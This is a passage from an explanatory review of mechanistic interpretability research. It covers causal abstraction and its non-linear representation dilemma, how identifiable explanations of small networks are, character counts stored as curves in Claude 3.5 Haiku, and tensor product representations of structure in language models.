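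Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024 that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that what counts as an illusion depends on what one means by a cause. They also argued that a subspace found this way can still be used to predict and control what the network does. (Geiger was also an author of the published version of the objection.) Méloux, Portet and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), think the dispute goes away once both sides state what they want an explanation for. That seems right as far as control is concerned, since the toy network's output can be controlled through the sum of the first two neurons. But it is a mistake to say that the network stores the number there, and the claim that Alpaca decides by checking two boundaries is also a claim about how a network works, not just how to control it. Testing new prompts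 may not reveal such a mistake, because in the toy network the dormant pathway works equally well for every input.

### Any network and any algorithm

The search in Alpaca considered only rotations, which amounts to assuming that the variables lie along directions. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the rotation can be any invertible function $\phi$, which they call an alignment map. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five conditions:

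1. There are at most countably many inputs, as there are with texts.
2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activation.
3. At every layer, for each possible answer, some activation makes the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in their proper order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The match covers all interventions that copy values from other inputs, including several at once.

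To illustrate the proof, suppose a version of Alpaca makes no mistakes and we want to show that it uses the mid-point. By the second condition, each activation identifies the input it came from. Since there are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, $\phi$ can give each activation new coordinates, each of which is by itself a serial number for the whole input. We assign the first coordinate to the mid-point $m$. For the source in the earlier example, we look up its serial number and find bounds of 3.00 and 8.00, which give $m=5.50$.

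A swap now puts the source's serial number in the first coordinate and leaves the base's serial number in the rest. No ordinary run produces this combination, so we can choose which activation the inverse of $\phi$ maps it to. The two serial numbers identify both inputs, so we can work out that the mid-point algorithm would answer "no". We choose an unused activation from which the network also answers "no". The third condition guarantees that such activations exist, and Sutter and colleagues show that there are uncountably many, so we never run out. If we do this for every combination, the algorithm and the network agree after every swap. When an algorithm has variables in several layers, the spare neurons carry the serial numbers from one layer to the next.

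The same recipe works for the boundary algorithm, or any other correct algorithm, and it doesn't use the way the network compares prices. The map carries out the whole algorithm, and the network only turns the result into a word. The nonlinear probe for Othello did something similar, though much milder, when it converted "mine" and "yours" into "black" and "white" itself.

Such a map would be extremely complicated, and the proof doesn't show that anyone could find it by training. It also treats activations as exact real numbers, which computers only approximate. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested the idea, using reversible neural networks as alignment maps. They first trained small networks with three layers of 16 neurons on the task with the two pairs of items. With rotations, the match to the algorithm with two comparisons was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones.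 With a nonlinear map, the match was almost perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the algorithm's variables depended on the kind of map used. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex map scored over 80 per cent.

They then tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Ann and Bob went to the shop. Bob gave the milk to", which should continue with "Ann". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the search could match the algorithm to models of every size. The match was perfect for untrained models, so a perfect match doesn't seem to depend on the fifth condition. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training. Rotations did badly at first and improved roughly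 as the model learned the task.

This leads to what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers permit only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but if they permit every map, they will find any algorithm they look for, even in a network that can't do the task. Between these extremes, more complex maps score better, and there is no agreed point at which a map becomes too complex. The debate about how powerful a probe should be had the same difficulty, and Sutter and colleagues say nobody settled it. They are inclined to trust the linear maps here because the maps' scores follow the model's performance, but they admit they can't justify this formally. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves. The same could be true of the rotation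 that scored 0.90 on Alpaca, since Alpaca itself is right only 85 per cent of the time.

### Control without much explanation

The theorem revives an old worry in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if we can match physical states to computational states however we like, saying that an object carries out a computation tells us almost nothing about it. David Chalmers and others replied that the object must also have the right causal structure. Sutter and colleagues have shown that adding a causal requirement doesn't solve the problem for neural networks.

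Geiger and colleagues accept the result that, if all translations are permitted, nearly every network implements every algorithm for its task, and they are willing to use the word "implement" in this weak sense. Each match still gives an experimenter a way, at least in principle, to control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every true statement about implementation explains something.

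They give the example of a circuit for the two pairs of items that computes whether the first pair matches and separately computes the final answer, but never checks the second pair by itself. The final answer is "yes" exactly when the two comparisons agree, so anyone who knows the first comparison and the final answer can work out the second comparison. A change of coordinates therefore turns this circuit into the obvious algorithm with two comparisons. But most people would hesitate to say that the circuit represents whether the second pair matches. To change only the first comparison in the new coordinates, an experimenter has to replace the rules for two parts of the circuit at once.

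Geiger and colleagues hold that a good explanation should predict what the system does in untested situations. Suppose a child succeeds with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she really compares the two relations, she should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, provided she can tell them apart. An alignment map full of serial numbers can't give this prediction, because it has no entry for arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jing Huang and others, in which variables located by linear maps helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

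The experiments support this reply to some extent. The rotations for Alpaca worked on new prompts, while those for its untrained version didn't. Sutter and colleagues also found that their nonlinear maps for the sentences about givers failed on names that hadn't appeared in training. But the same maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, even in untrained models. A map can therefore generalise to some new inputs even when the match is empty, so we now have to decide how different the new inputs must be, rather than how complex a map may be. That is probably easier in practice, because someone who claims that Alpaca compares prices can at least say which prompts the claim should cover.

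### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Even with a strict limit on alignment maps, several algorithms may fit the same network. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one value for each of its parameters. Méloux and colleagues tested whether explanations are identifiable in a similar sense, with the usual criteria in mechanistic interpretability allowing only one. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation.

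Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, a function of two binary inputs that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One is "$a$ or $b$, but not both", and another is "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". These are different algorithms because they compute different intermediate values.

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. The first search looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and then for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. It found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 explanations altogether. The second search started from two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate gates with an interchange intervention accuracy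 of 1. Both algorithms had such matches, 159 in total after the researchers discarded those that were narrower versions of others.

Even a single neuron can have two readings. Suppose its values for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.1. If we count everything above 0.2 as "true", the neuron computes "or". If we put the threshold at 0.8, it computes "and". Later neurons rule out some combinations of readings, but many remain.

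The problem grew quickly with the size of the network. These are the median numbers of explanations, leaving out networks for which the search found none:

| Search | 2 neurons per hidden layer | 5 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Starting from algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one explanation in the search from circuits, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one in the search from algorithms. The counts from circuits are lower bounds because the researchers examined only the sparser circuits.

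But the totals exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A network with two working copies of one mechanism would then have two conflicting explanations, although a description that mentions both copies would be better than either. They also count a circuit as new if it adds one neuron that makes no difference. The serious problem is that two different algorithms both passed a perfect interchange test.

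XOR is also an extreme case. It has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so an explanation makes few predictions that could fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, and then showed no clear change. This fits Geiger and colleagues' point about prediction, since a richer task gives a wrong explanation more chances to fail. The clock and pizza accounts of modular addition also gave the same answers, but researchers could tell them apart because they predicted different scores and failures.

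Using a larger network doesn't seem to solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues trained one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, examined only its last few layers, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 if it has any.

They describe two responses. One is to accept several explanations as long as each is useful, as physicists do with two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. The other is to require more of an explanation, for example that it account for every part of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, so choosing the simplest wouldn't be enough. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

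Nobody has made a list of possible algorithms for Alpaca like the one for XOR. Wu and colleagues chose their four by hand, and Méloux and colleagues point out that there is no systematic way to choose. A fifth candidate could have a single variable with three values: below the range, inside it and above it. It would answer every question correctly, and in the first example it would predict "no" after the swap, because the base would take the source's value, "above". Wu and colleagues didn't test it. If it scored as well as the algorithm with two boundary checks, perhaps using different coordinates, we couldn't tell from the scores alone which algorithm Alpaca relies on.

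## Character counts stored as a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The researchers who studied Alpaca wrote down candidate algorithms and then searched the network for matching variables. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic worked in the opposite direction in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, where the manifolds are curves. They picked something that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, already does well and traced the quantities it computes in doing it.

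Haiku has to predict where lines break in text with a fixed line width, such as email archives and court rulings, because a newline is a token like any other. But its input is a list of token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token contains. Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a collection of prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the newlines with high probability by the third line.

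### One line worked through

In the main example, Gurnee and colleagues use a limit of 50 characters. The current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long and leaves room for 8 more. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 with the space before it, so Haiku should predict a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead of 13, the next word is "tin", which needs only 4 and fits. With $w$ for the width, $i$ for the count so far and $\ell$ for the length of the next word, the line should break when $w-i-\ell$ is negative:

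$$50-42-9=-1 \qquad\qquad 50-42-4=4$$

Haiku also has to infer the line width. An earlier line in the example has 49 characters, and the next line starts with "the", so the width must be between 49 and 52. At 51 or 52, "aluminum" would fit. Gurnee and colleagues didn't establish how well Haiku uses such bounds or how it combines several earlier lines.

### Why a curve separates counts better than a line

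Haiku stores the character count along a twisting curve rather than a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by averaging the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation. A linear probe can still recover the count from the residual stream after layer 1, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, much as one can tell how far along a spring a point is from its height alone.

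The advantage of a curve is that it keeps neighbouring counts apart without using very long vectors, which cause trouble in a transformer because it repeatedly rescales its activations. Suppose no vector may be longer than 1. This table compares four ways of storing 150 counts:

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
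| Curve combining two circles | 4 | 0.21 |
| A separate dimension for each count | 150 | 1.41 |

The third arrangement is

$$v_i=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(\cos\theta_i,\ \sin\theta_i,\ \cos7\theta_i,\ \sin7\theta_i),\qquad \theta_i=\frac{2\pi i}{150}$$

In this illustrative curve, vectors can become more similar as their counts get further apart. Two vectors 11 counts apart have a cosine similarity of about −0.05, while two vectors 21 counts apart have one of 0.81, because the position on the faster circle has nearly returned to where it started. Haiku's actual curve has fainter ripples of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues show that such ripples appear whenever one squeezes many vectors into a few dimensions while keeping neighbouring counts similar and distant counts as distinct as possible.

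A dictionary of learned features gives another description of the curve. Ten features each cover a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and these ranges overlap and widen as the count grows. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. After layer 1, probes for the count are off by about five characters, which is too much when a single character can change the result, but the curve becomes sharper in later layers.

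Several attention heads build the curve together. In the first layer, each head roughly estimates the character count by multiplying the number of tokens since the last newline by an average token length of about four characters, then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, so the curve appears only when the outputs are added together.

### Comparing the count with the width

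Haiku subtracts the count from the width using attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier one, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. The newline at the end of a line represents that line's width as a point on a second curve. In the residual stream, the two curves are poorly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. A boundary head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that the similarity is close to 1 when the width slightly exceeds the count. A random head in the same layer doesn't produce this alignment.

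On a plain circle, where each character is a turn by the angle $\omega$, rotating the count forward by $\varepsilon$ characters gives

$$\text{query}_i\cdot\text{key}_w=\cos\big(\omega(i+\varepsilon-w)\big)$$

This is largest when $\varepsilon$ characters are left, whatever the width. If Haiku stored the count and the width as single numbers, the same operation would multiply them, and the product would keep growing as the line got longer.

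One head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17, so Haiku adds the outputs of several heads with different values of $\varepsilon$. The sum distinguishes all the distances that matter.

Late in the network, the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions. If we simplify each to one axis, "tin" puts the example at the point (8, 4) and "aluminum" puts it at (8, 9). The boundary where the two numbers are equal separates these points, so a weighted sum of the coordinates is enough to decide whether the next word fits. Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to average activations and tested it on real text. It correctly ranks a place where a newline belongs against one where it doesn't 91 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that this can't be the whole mechanism, since some words consist of several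 tokens.

### Erasing, replacing and disturbing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve by setting the activations in its subspace to zero at an early layer. This greatly increased Haiku's loss where the next token was a newline, and had little effect elsewhere. They compared this with zeroing a random subspace of the same size.

They also replaced the count in the "aluminum" example. With $\mu_c$ for the average activation at count $c$, the change is

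$$h'=h-\mu_{42}+\mu_c$$

The researchers made the replacement at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers. Replacing only the six dimensions the curve occupies changed whether Haiku broke the line. The same kind of replacement also worked for the number of characters left.

Another test changed the text instead of the activations. Some of the attention heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also respond to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of changes to computer code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the example without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it, and Haiku no longer predicted the newline as before. The researchers tested 180 pairs of characters, and most lowered the newline's probability only moderately from its original 0.79. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly code symbols, and the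 size of the drop correlated with how much they drew the heads' attention away from the previous newline. This is a good example of misrepresentation because the number of characters in a line is a plain fact about the text, and the mechanism that estimates it can get it wrong.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried using only probes and interventions, without success. They were looking for a mixture of token position and line width, which Haiku doesn't represent cleanly, and they found out which quantities to separate only by examining the learned features. Even then, the features' role became clear only in tests on synthetic text. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeats the analysis on openly available models and reports that automatic labels for features often miss their role in counting.

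*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* tracks the curve during the training of a small transformer. Erasing the subspace that encodes the character count has no effect early in training, but does increasing damage as the curve forms and the network begins to place newlines accurately.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), Todd, Haklay and colleagues turned the finding into a training method. They trained a small set of added weights in Llama-3.1-8B to pull the model's internal character count towards an ideal helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring, without training it on the correct output. The model's average error in placing newlines fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the correct output reduced it to 4.6.

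### Circles for days and helices for numbers

Language models also encode other ordered concepts as curves. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions about days and months, and that the circles represent time as continuous.

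In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models store numbers as generalised helices, which combine a coordinate that grows steadily with the number and circles of several periods. The models add with the clock algorithm described earlier for small networks. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect this is more accurate than adding along a straight line. In preliminary tests, the straight-line part of one model's encoding was too noisy for accurate addition.

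Finding a circle doesn't show that the network computes with it. Todd and colleagues also studied questions such as "What month is four months after June?". They relied on work by Feucht and others, who found that Llama-3.1-8B answers these using circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, as for ordinary decimal numbers, rather than every 12. This casts doubt on the earlier account of how Llama uses the circle of months. Training Llama only to tidy up the decimal circles raised its accuracy from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent, compared with 71.9 per cent for training on the correct answers.

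A further test weakens this evidence for the decimal circles. Todd and colleagues copied just the tidied circles into the original model, and its accuracy rose only to 37.3 per cent, no better than after copying a random subspace of the same size. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. The training had therefore changed something else that mattered, so its success can't by itself confirm that the model relies on the circles.

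The circle of weekdays may not be continuous either. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama's activation around the circle in equal steps. At an early layer, the output hardly changed near each of the seven days and changed rapidly in between. At a late layer, the change was smoother. Clock times such as those in "It was 9 pm on Tuesday" shifted the activation towards a neighbouring day, as Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

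They then gave the model sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for "Wednesday" along the circle, which barely changed the predicted hour. Moving it off the circle, in a direction taken from the difference between late and early times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. So Llama encodes the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays.

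### Whether a curve can be linear

These results refute a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every concept has a single direction and a larger value means moving further along it. Chris Olah, replying to Engels and colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), accepts that earlier definitions, including his own team's, conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly. He argues that the second claim matters more. It means that features combine by adding their vectors, and that a feature becomes more intense as its vector gets longer.

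A curve can meet both conditions. Each point on it defines a ray from the origin with a fixed meaning. Doubling the vector for a count of 20 would represent 20 more strongly, not 40. Gurnee and colleagues interpret Haiku's curve this way, treating position on the curve as the estimated count and vector length as the model's confidence in that estimate.

Under Olah's definition, researchers can still do much of what they do with directions. A probe can still find a direction for "about 40 characters", and adding a vector can still change behaviour. But the definition drops the assumption, common when steering models, that pushing further in one direction gives more of the same quantity. To raise the count, one has to move along the curve. This weaker hypothesis could still be false, for example if a short vector stood for one count and a longer vector in the same direction stood for another.

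Olah also asks when a curve is one feature and when it is a collection of separate ones. His test is whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues' evidence suggests that the weekdays fail this test and look like seven separate features arranged in a circle. They may still be linear in his sense, since uncertainty about the day mostly moves the activation along a ray instead of around the circle. The character count is a better candidate for a single feature, because neighbouring counts overlap heavily and examples from all along the curve occur in ordinary text. Olah says he isn't confident that any of these definitions will last.

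### When training produces straight directions

Two mathematical theories explain why some concepts do get a straight direction that works in every context. Suppose a network sees squares and circles, each either red or blue. Let $u_{\text{red}}$ be the average activation for red squares minus that for red circles, and define $u_{\text{blue}}$ in the same way. Their alignment is

$$\alpha=\frac{u_{\text{red}}\cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\lVert u_{\text{red}}\rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert}$$

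If $\alpha$ is 1, shape has the same direction whatever the colour.

*A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a network with one hidden layer has perfect alignment at every global minimum of its training loss. The network must learn a separate two-valued label for each concept, with a penalty on large weights and equal numbers of examples for each combination of labels. The inputs must either be unrelated to one another or already reflect the labels. For deeper networks, the paper proves only that an aligned solution is a local minimum, so training could settle on a better solution without aligned directions.

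Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate how alignment develops during training. In a simple linear network, it ends at

$$\alpha_\infty=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

Here $\nu_x$ is the variation in the inputs that depends on the combination of shape and colour, divided by the variation that depends on shape alone. $\nu_y$ is the same ratio for the targets. If the targets are separate labels for shape and colour, $\nu_y$ is 0 and alignment is perfect. With $\nu_x=1$ and $\nu_y=0.25$, alignment is one third.

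Alignment affects how well probes work in new contexts. Suppose a probe trained on red shapes would misclassify 2.3 per cent of blue ones if alignment were perfect. By Yang and colleagues' approximation, the error rate would rise to about 25 per cent if alignment were one third and nothing else changed. Their theory also predicts that alignment improves with depth and is weaker after a nonlinear step than before it. They found this weakening in the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, where removing the nonlinearity helped probes carry over to new contexts.

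Both theories concern concepts with two values, such as singular and plural. They don't cover a character count, whose 150 ordered values have to be represented in a few dimensions.

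## Roles and fillers in the vectors of language models

Claude 3.5 Haiku can store a character count as a single point on a curve. A sentence is harder to store because its meaning depends on how several words fit together. The linear representation hypothesis, in its simplest form, treats a network's state as a sum of concept vectors. Suppose "cats" has the vector (2, 1) and "dogs" has (1, 3). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both become (3, 4). To distinguish them, a network has to record which word fills which position, as well as which words are present. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. It also arises with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4.

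One solution is to have separate vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". This keeps the sum, but it requires a vector for every combination of word and position. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published a different solution, the tensor product representation, which builds each combination from one vector for the word and another for the position. He intended it as a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that ordinary networks learn such representations by themselves. (Smolensky is one of the four authors.)

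### Binding two words to two positions

In Smolensky's terms, the words are fillers and the positions are roles. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector and arranges the results in a matrix. Suppose "subject" has the vector (1, 0) and "object" has (1, 1). "Cats chase dogs" then becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&3\end{pmatrix}$$

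Swapping the words gives a different matrix, with rows (3, 2) and (4, 1).

Getting a word back out is called unbinding. As *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) explains, each role needs an unbinding vector whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other role. For "subject", this is (1, −1), and

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

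which is "cats". The vector for "object" is (0, 1), and it gives (1, 3), or "dogs". Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

Networks store lists of numbers, not matrices, and may use any coordinates. McCoy and colleagues therefore add a learned matrix $W$ and a fixed vector $b$, so that the encoding of a whole structure is

$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

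where $f_i$ is a filler and $r_i$ is its role. $W$ can stretch, rotate and mix the entries until no single number in $E$ has an obvious meaning. But the formula still rules out most ways of encoding a list. For example, if the roles are positions counted from the left, then

$$E(\text{Q M Z})-E(\text{Q S})+E(\text{V S})=E(\text{V M Z})$$

because the contributions of Q and S cancel. An arbitrary function of letter lists has no reason to obey this equation.

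### Replacing an encoder with the formula

McCoy and colleagues call their test DISCOVER. Their first example is a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, trained to reverse lists of up to six letters. One half of the network, the encoder, compresses the list into 64 numbers, and the other half, the decoder, writes out the reversed list from them. The test has three steps:

1. The researchers choose a set of roles and assign one to each letter.
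2. They adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the encoder's. The network itself stays fixed.
3. On new lists, they give the decoder the formula's output in place of the encoder's, and count how often it still produces the whole correct answer.

This test is harder to pass than a probe because the formula has to provide everything the decoder needs, while a probe can succeed by finding one property among many.

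They tried five sets of roles:

| Roles | Role of M in "Q M Z C" | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | second | 6 |
| Position from the right | third from last | 6 |
| Both positions | second, and third from last | 21 |
| Neighbouring letters | between Q and Z | 729 |
| No order | present | 1 |

Using each letter's position from both the left and the right, the decoder was right at least 99.98 per cent of the time in each of ten trained copies of the network. It did nearly as well with positions from the right alone, but badly with positions from the left alone, which makes sense for a network that has to start with the last letter.

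They repeated this with four architectures and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its start and end. With both positions as roles, the average score was at least 97.3 per cent in all twelve combinations. Using neighbouring letters as roles always gave lower scores, despite offering 35 times as many roles, so the number of adjustable parameters doesn't explain the results. The formula without order failed on all three tasks but did reasonably well on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. This formula therefore fails when the roles are wrong, unlike unrestricted alignment maps, which can match any algorithm to a network.

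### Full stops in seven language models

A language model has a separate vector for each token at each layer, rather than a single vector for the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues took the sentence's vector from the full stop, because it is the first token whose vector can draw on the whole sentence. They studied seven models, including Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b.

First, they trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's vector alone. They counted a reconstruction as correct only if every word was in the right place. The transformer was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It was typically right for more than 85 per cent of lists of three to five nouns and more than half of the more complex sentences.

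The researchers then gave this transformer the formula's vectors. With suitable roles, its reconstructions were still perfect for the simple sentences and about as good as before for the lists. For complex sentences, roles based on a word's position, counted from both ends of the sentence, worked much better than grammatical roles such as "subject of the main verb". The full stop's vector therefore seems to encode mainly word order. The result was the same when they retrained the transformer to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence.

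The formula's vectors worked better than the real ones for the complex sentences. Replacing the real vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with the formula's raised accuracy from 71 to 96 per cent. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors have this structure with noise added, and that the formula removes the noise. This is reasonable, because the transformer was trained only on real vectors. But the researchers calculate the formula's vectors from the sentence itself, so these always contain the right words in the right places. The 25-point gain therefore shows which structure the transformer relies on, but not that GPT-OSS had stored those sentences accurately.

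### GPT-OSS on arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

In the tests on full stops, a newly trained transformer read the vectors, so they can't show whether the language models use this structure themselves. McCoy and colleagues therefore made GPT-OSS answer questions from the formula's vectors. They used six tasks:

- calculating expressions such as 7 + −6 * 3
- choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises about groups of people
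- predicting the output of short Python programs that change lists
- turning an active sentence into a passive one
- turning a past-tense sentence into the present tense
- turning a statement into a question

They replaced the vectors at all 25 layers for all input tokens except those in the instructions and worked examples that were the same in every prompt. GPT-OSS then wrote its answer as usual.

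With the most successful roles, each token's vector is assumed to contain that token and all earlier ones. Each role specifies the position of the stored word and the position of the token storing it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" is then the sum of three pairs, one of which binds "spy" to the role "subject noun, as stored at the verb". With these roles, average accuracy on each task was at most 2.36 percentage points below GPT-OSS's own, which ranged from 76 per cent on the logic problems to more than 96 per cent on four of the tasks. Roles that let each vector contain only its own token did worse, so the model needs the information about earlier words.

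On five of the six tasks, the best set had more roles than the next best set, which was based on word positions. On the sixth, the logic problems, it had fewer (1,772 against 1,956) and still did better.

The formula describes how GPT-OSS stores a problem, but not how the model solves it. For example, the formula adds up one contribution from each token, so no term depends on both −6 and 3, as their product does. It also doesn't explain how the model identifies which noun is the subject, because the researchers assign the roles using their own parsing rules. McCoy and colleagues compare their aim to describing the structure of a feather without explaining how it grows.

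### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

If an encoding is a sum of word-and-role pairs, it should be possible to change one pair and leave the rest alone. To change the last letter of "Q M Z" to U, for example, the researchers take the network's real encoding $h$ and calculate

$$h'=h-W(f_Z\otimes r_{\text{3rd}})+W(f_U\otimes r_{\text{3rd}})$$

They can also keep the word and change its role. To turn "The clever doctor helped the lawyer" into "The doctor helped the clever lawyer", they subtract "clever" as an adjective of the subject and add "clever" as an adjective of the object. In GPT-OSS, they have to do this at every layer, in the vector of every token that should contain the word.

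They tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and the average success rate was 90.3 per cent. Here are some of the results:

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change a number, such as the 3 in −2 + 3 * −4 to 8 | 97.8% |
| Change which function a Python program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective within a sentence | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase, such as "near the actor" | 89.2% |
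| Move a relative clause, such as "who helped the doctor" | 95.8% |

These edits are stronger evidence than the swaps in Alpaca, which came from a search trained to produce the right effect. McCoy and colleagues fitted their formula to match activations, not to make edits succeed.

The edits also suggest that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly in the vector of that word's own token, while information about structure is spread over other tokens. Changing only that vector was usually almost enough to replace one word with another, but it worked much less well when the researchers moved a word to a new role.

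Moving an adjective might just change its place in the word order. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared two changes:

- "The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the **popular** librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the **popular** librarian".

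In both, "popular" moves from fifth place to eighth, but its grammatical role changes differently. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other. In this example, each edit succeeded every time on its own sentence and never on the other. For some sentences with relative clauses, however, the wrong edit worked up to 61 per cent of the time, so word order may account for part of the success there, although grammatical structure clearly matters.

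### Pairs left out of the fit

The formula could fit a network's vectors even if the network doesn't build its pairs from parts. For the lists of nouns, McCoy and colleagues gave each of the 300 nouns a filler vector with 300 entries, and each of the 12 roles a role vector with 100 entries. With that many entries, the formula can learn an independent vector for each pair, as if "lion in first place" were unrelated to "lion in second place".

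They therefore left certain pairs out of the fit, such as C in third place for the letter lists, and then tested the formula on lists that contained those pairs. The formula can succeed on these lists only if the new pair can be worked out from C in other places and from other letters in third place. If the network had no system that allowed this, the best strategy would be to fill the remaining places with the remaining letters at random. With $n$ unfamiliar pairs, this succeeds with probability $1/n!$, or one time in six for three pairs.

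The formula performed well above this baseline for every combination of architecture and letter task except a transformer that took letters alternately from both ends. It also did so for the seven language models, apart from the earliest layer of some, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. The formula reproduces GPT-OSS's answers to familiar sums, but that gives little reason to think that the model combines numbers with positions in this systematic way.

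The test also needed an adjustment for three of the language models, where the ordinary fit got none of the examples with withheld pairs right. When the researchers added a penalty that discouraged the filler and role vectors from using many dimensions, accuracy rose to between 86 and 90 per cent. They chose the strength of the penalty using a separate set of withheld pairs. The penalty favours formulas with shared parts, but it can't make a prediction about an unseen pair correct.

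McCoy and colleagues checked this reasoning on networks whose structure they knew. One network's encoder followed the formula exactly, and another's used an unrelated random vector for each pair of role and filler. Both networks learned to copy lists with more than 99 per cent accuracy, and the formula matched both when the data used to fit it included every pair. When some pairs were withheld from that data, the formula still worked well on them for the first network but failed completely for the second.

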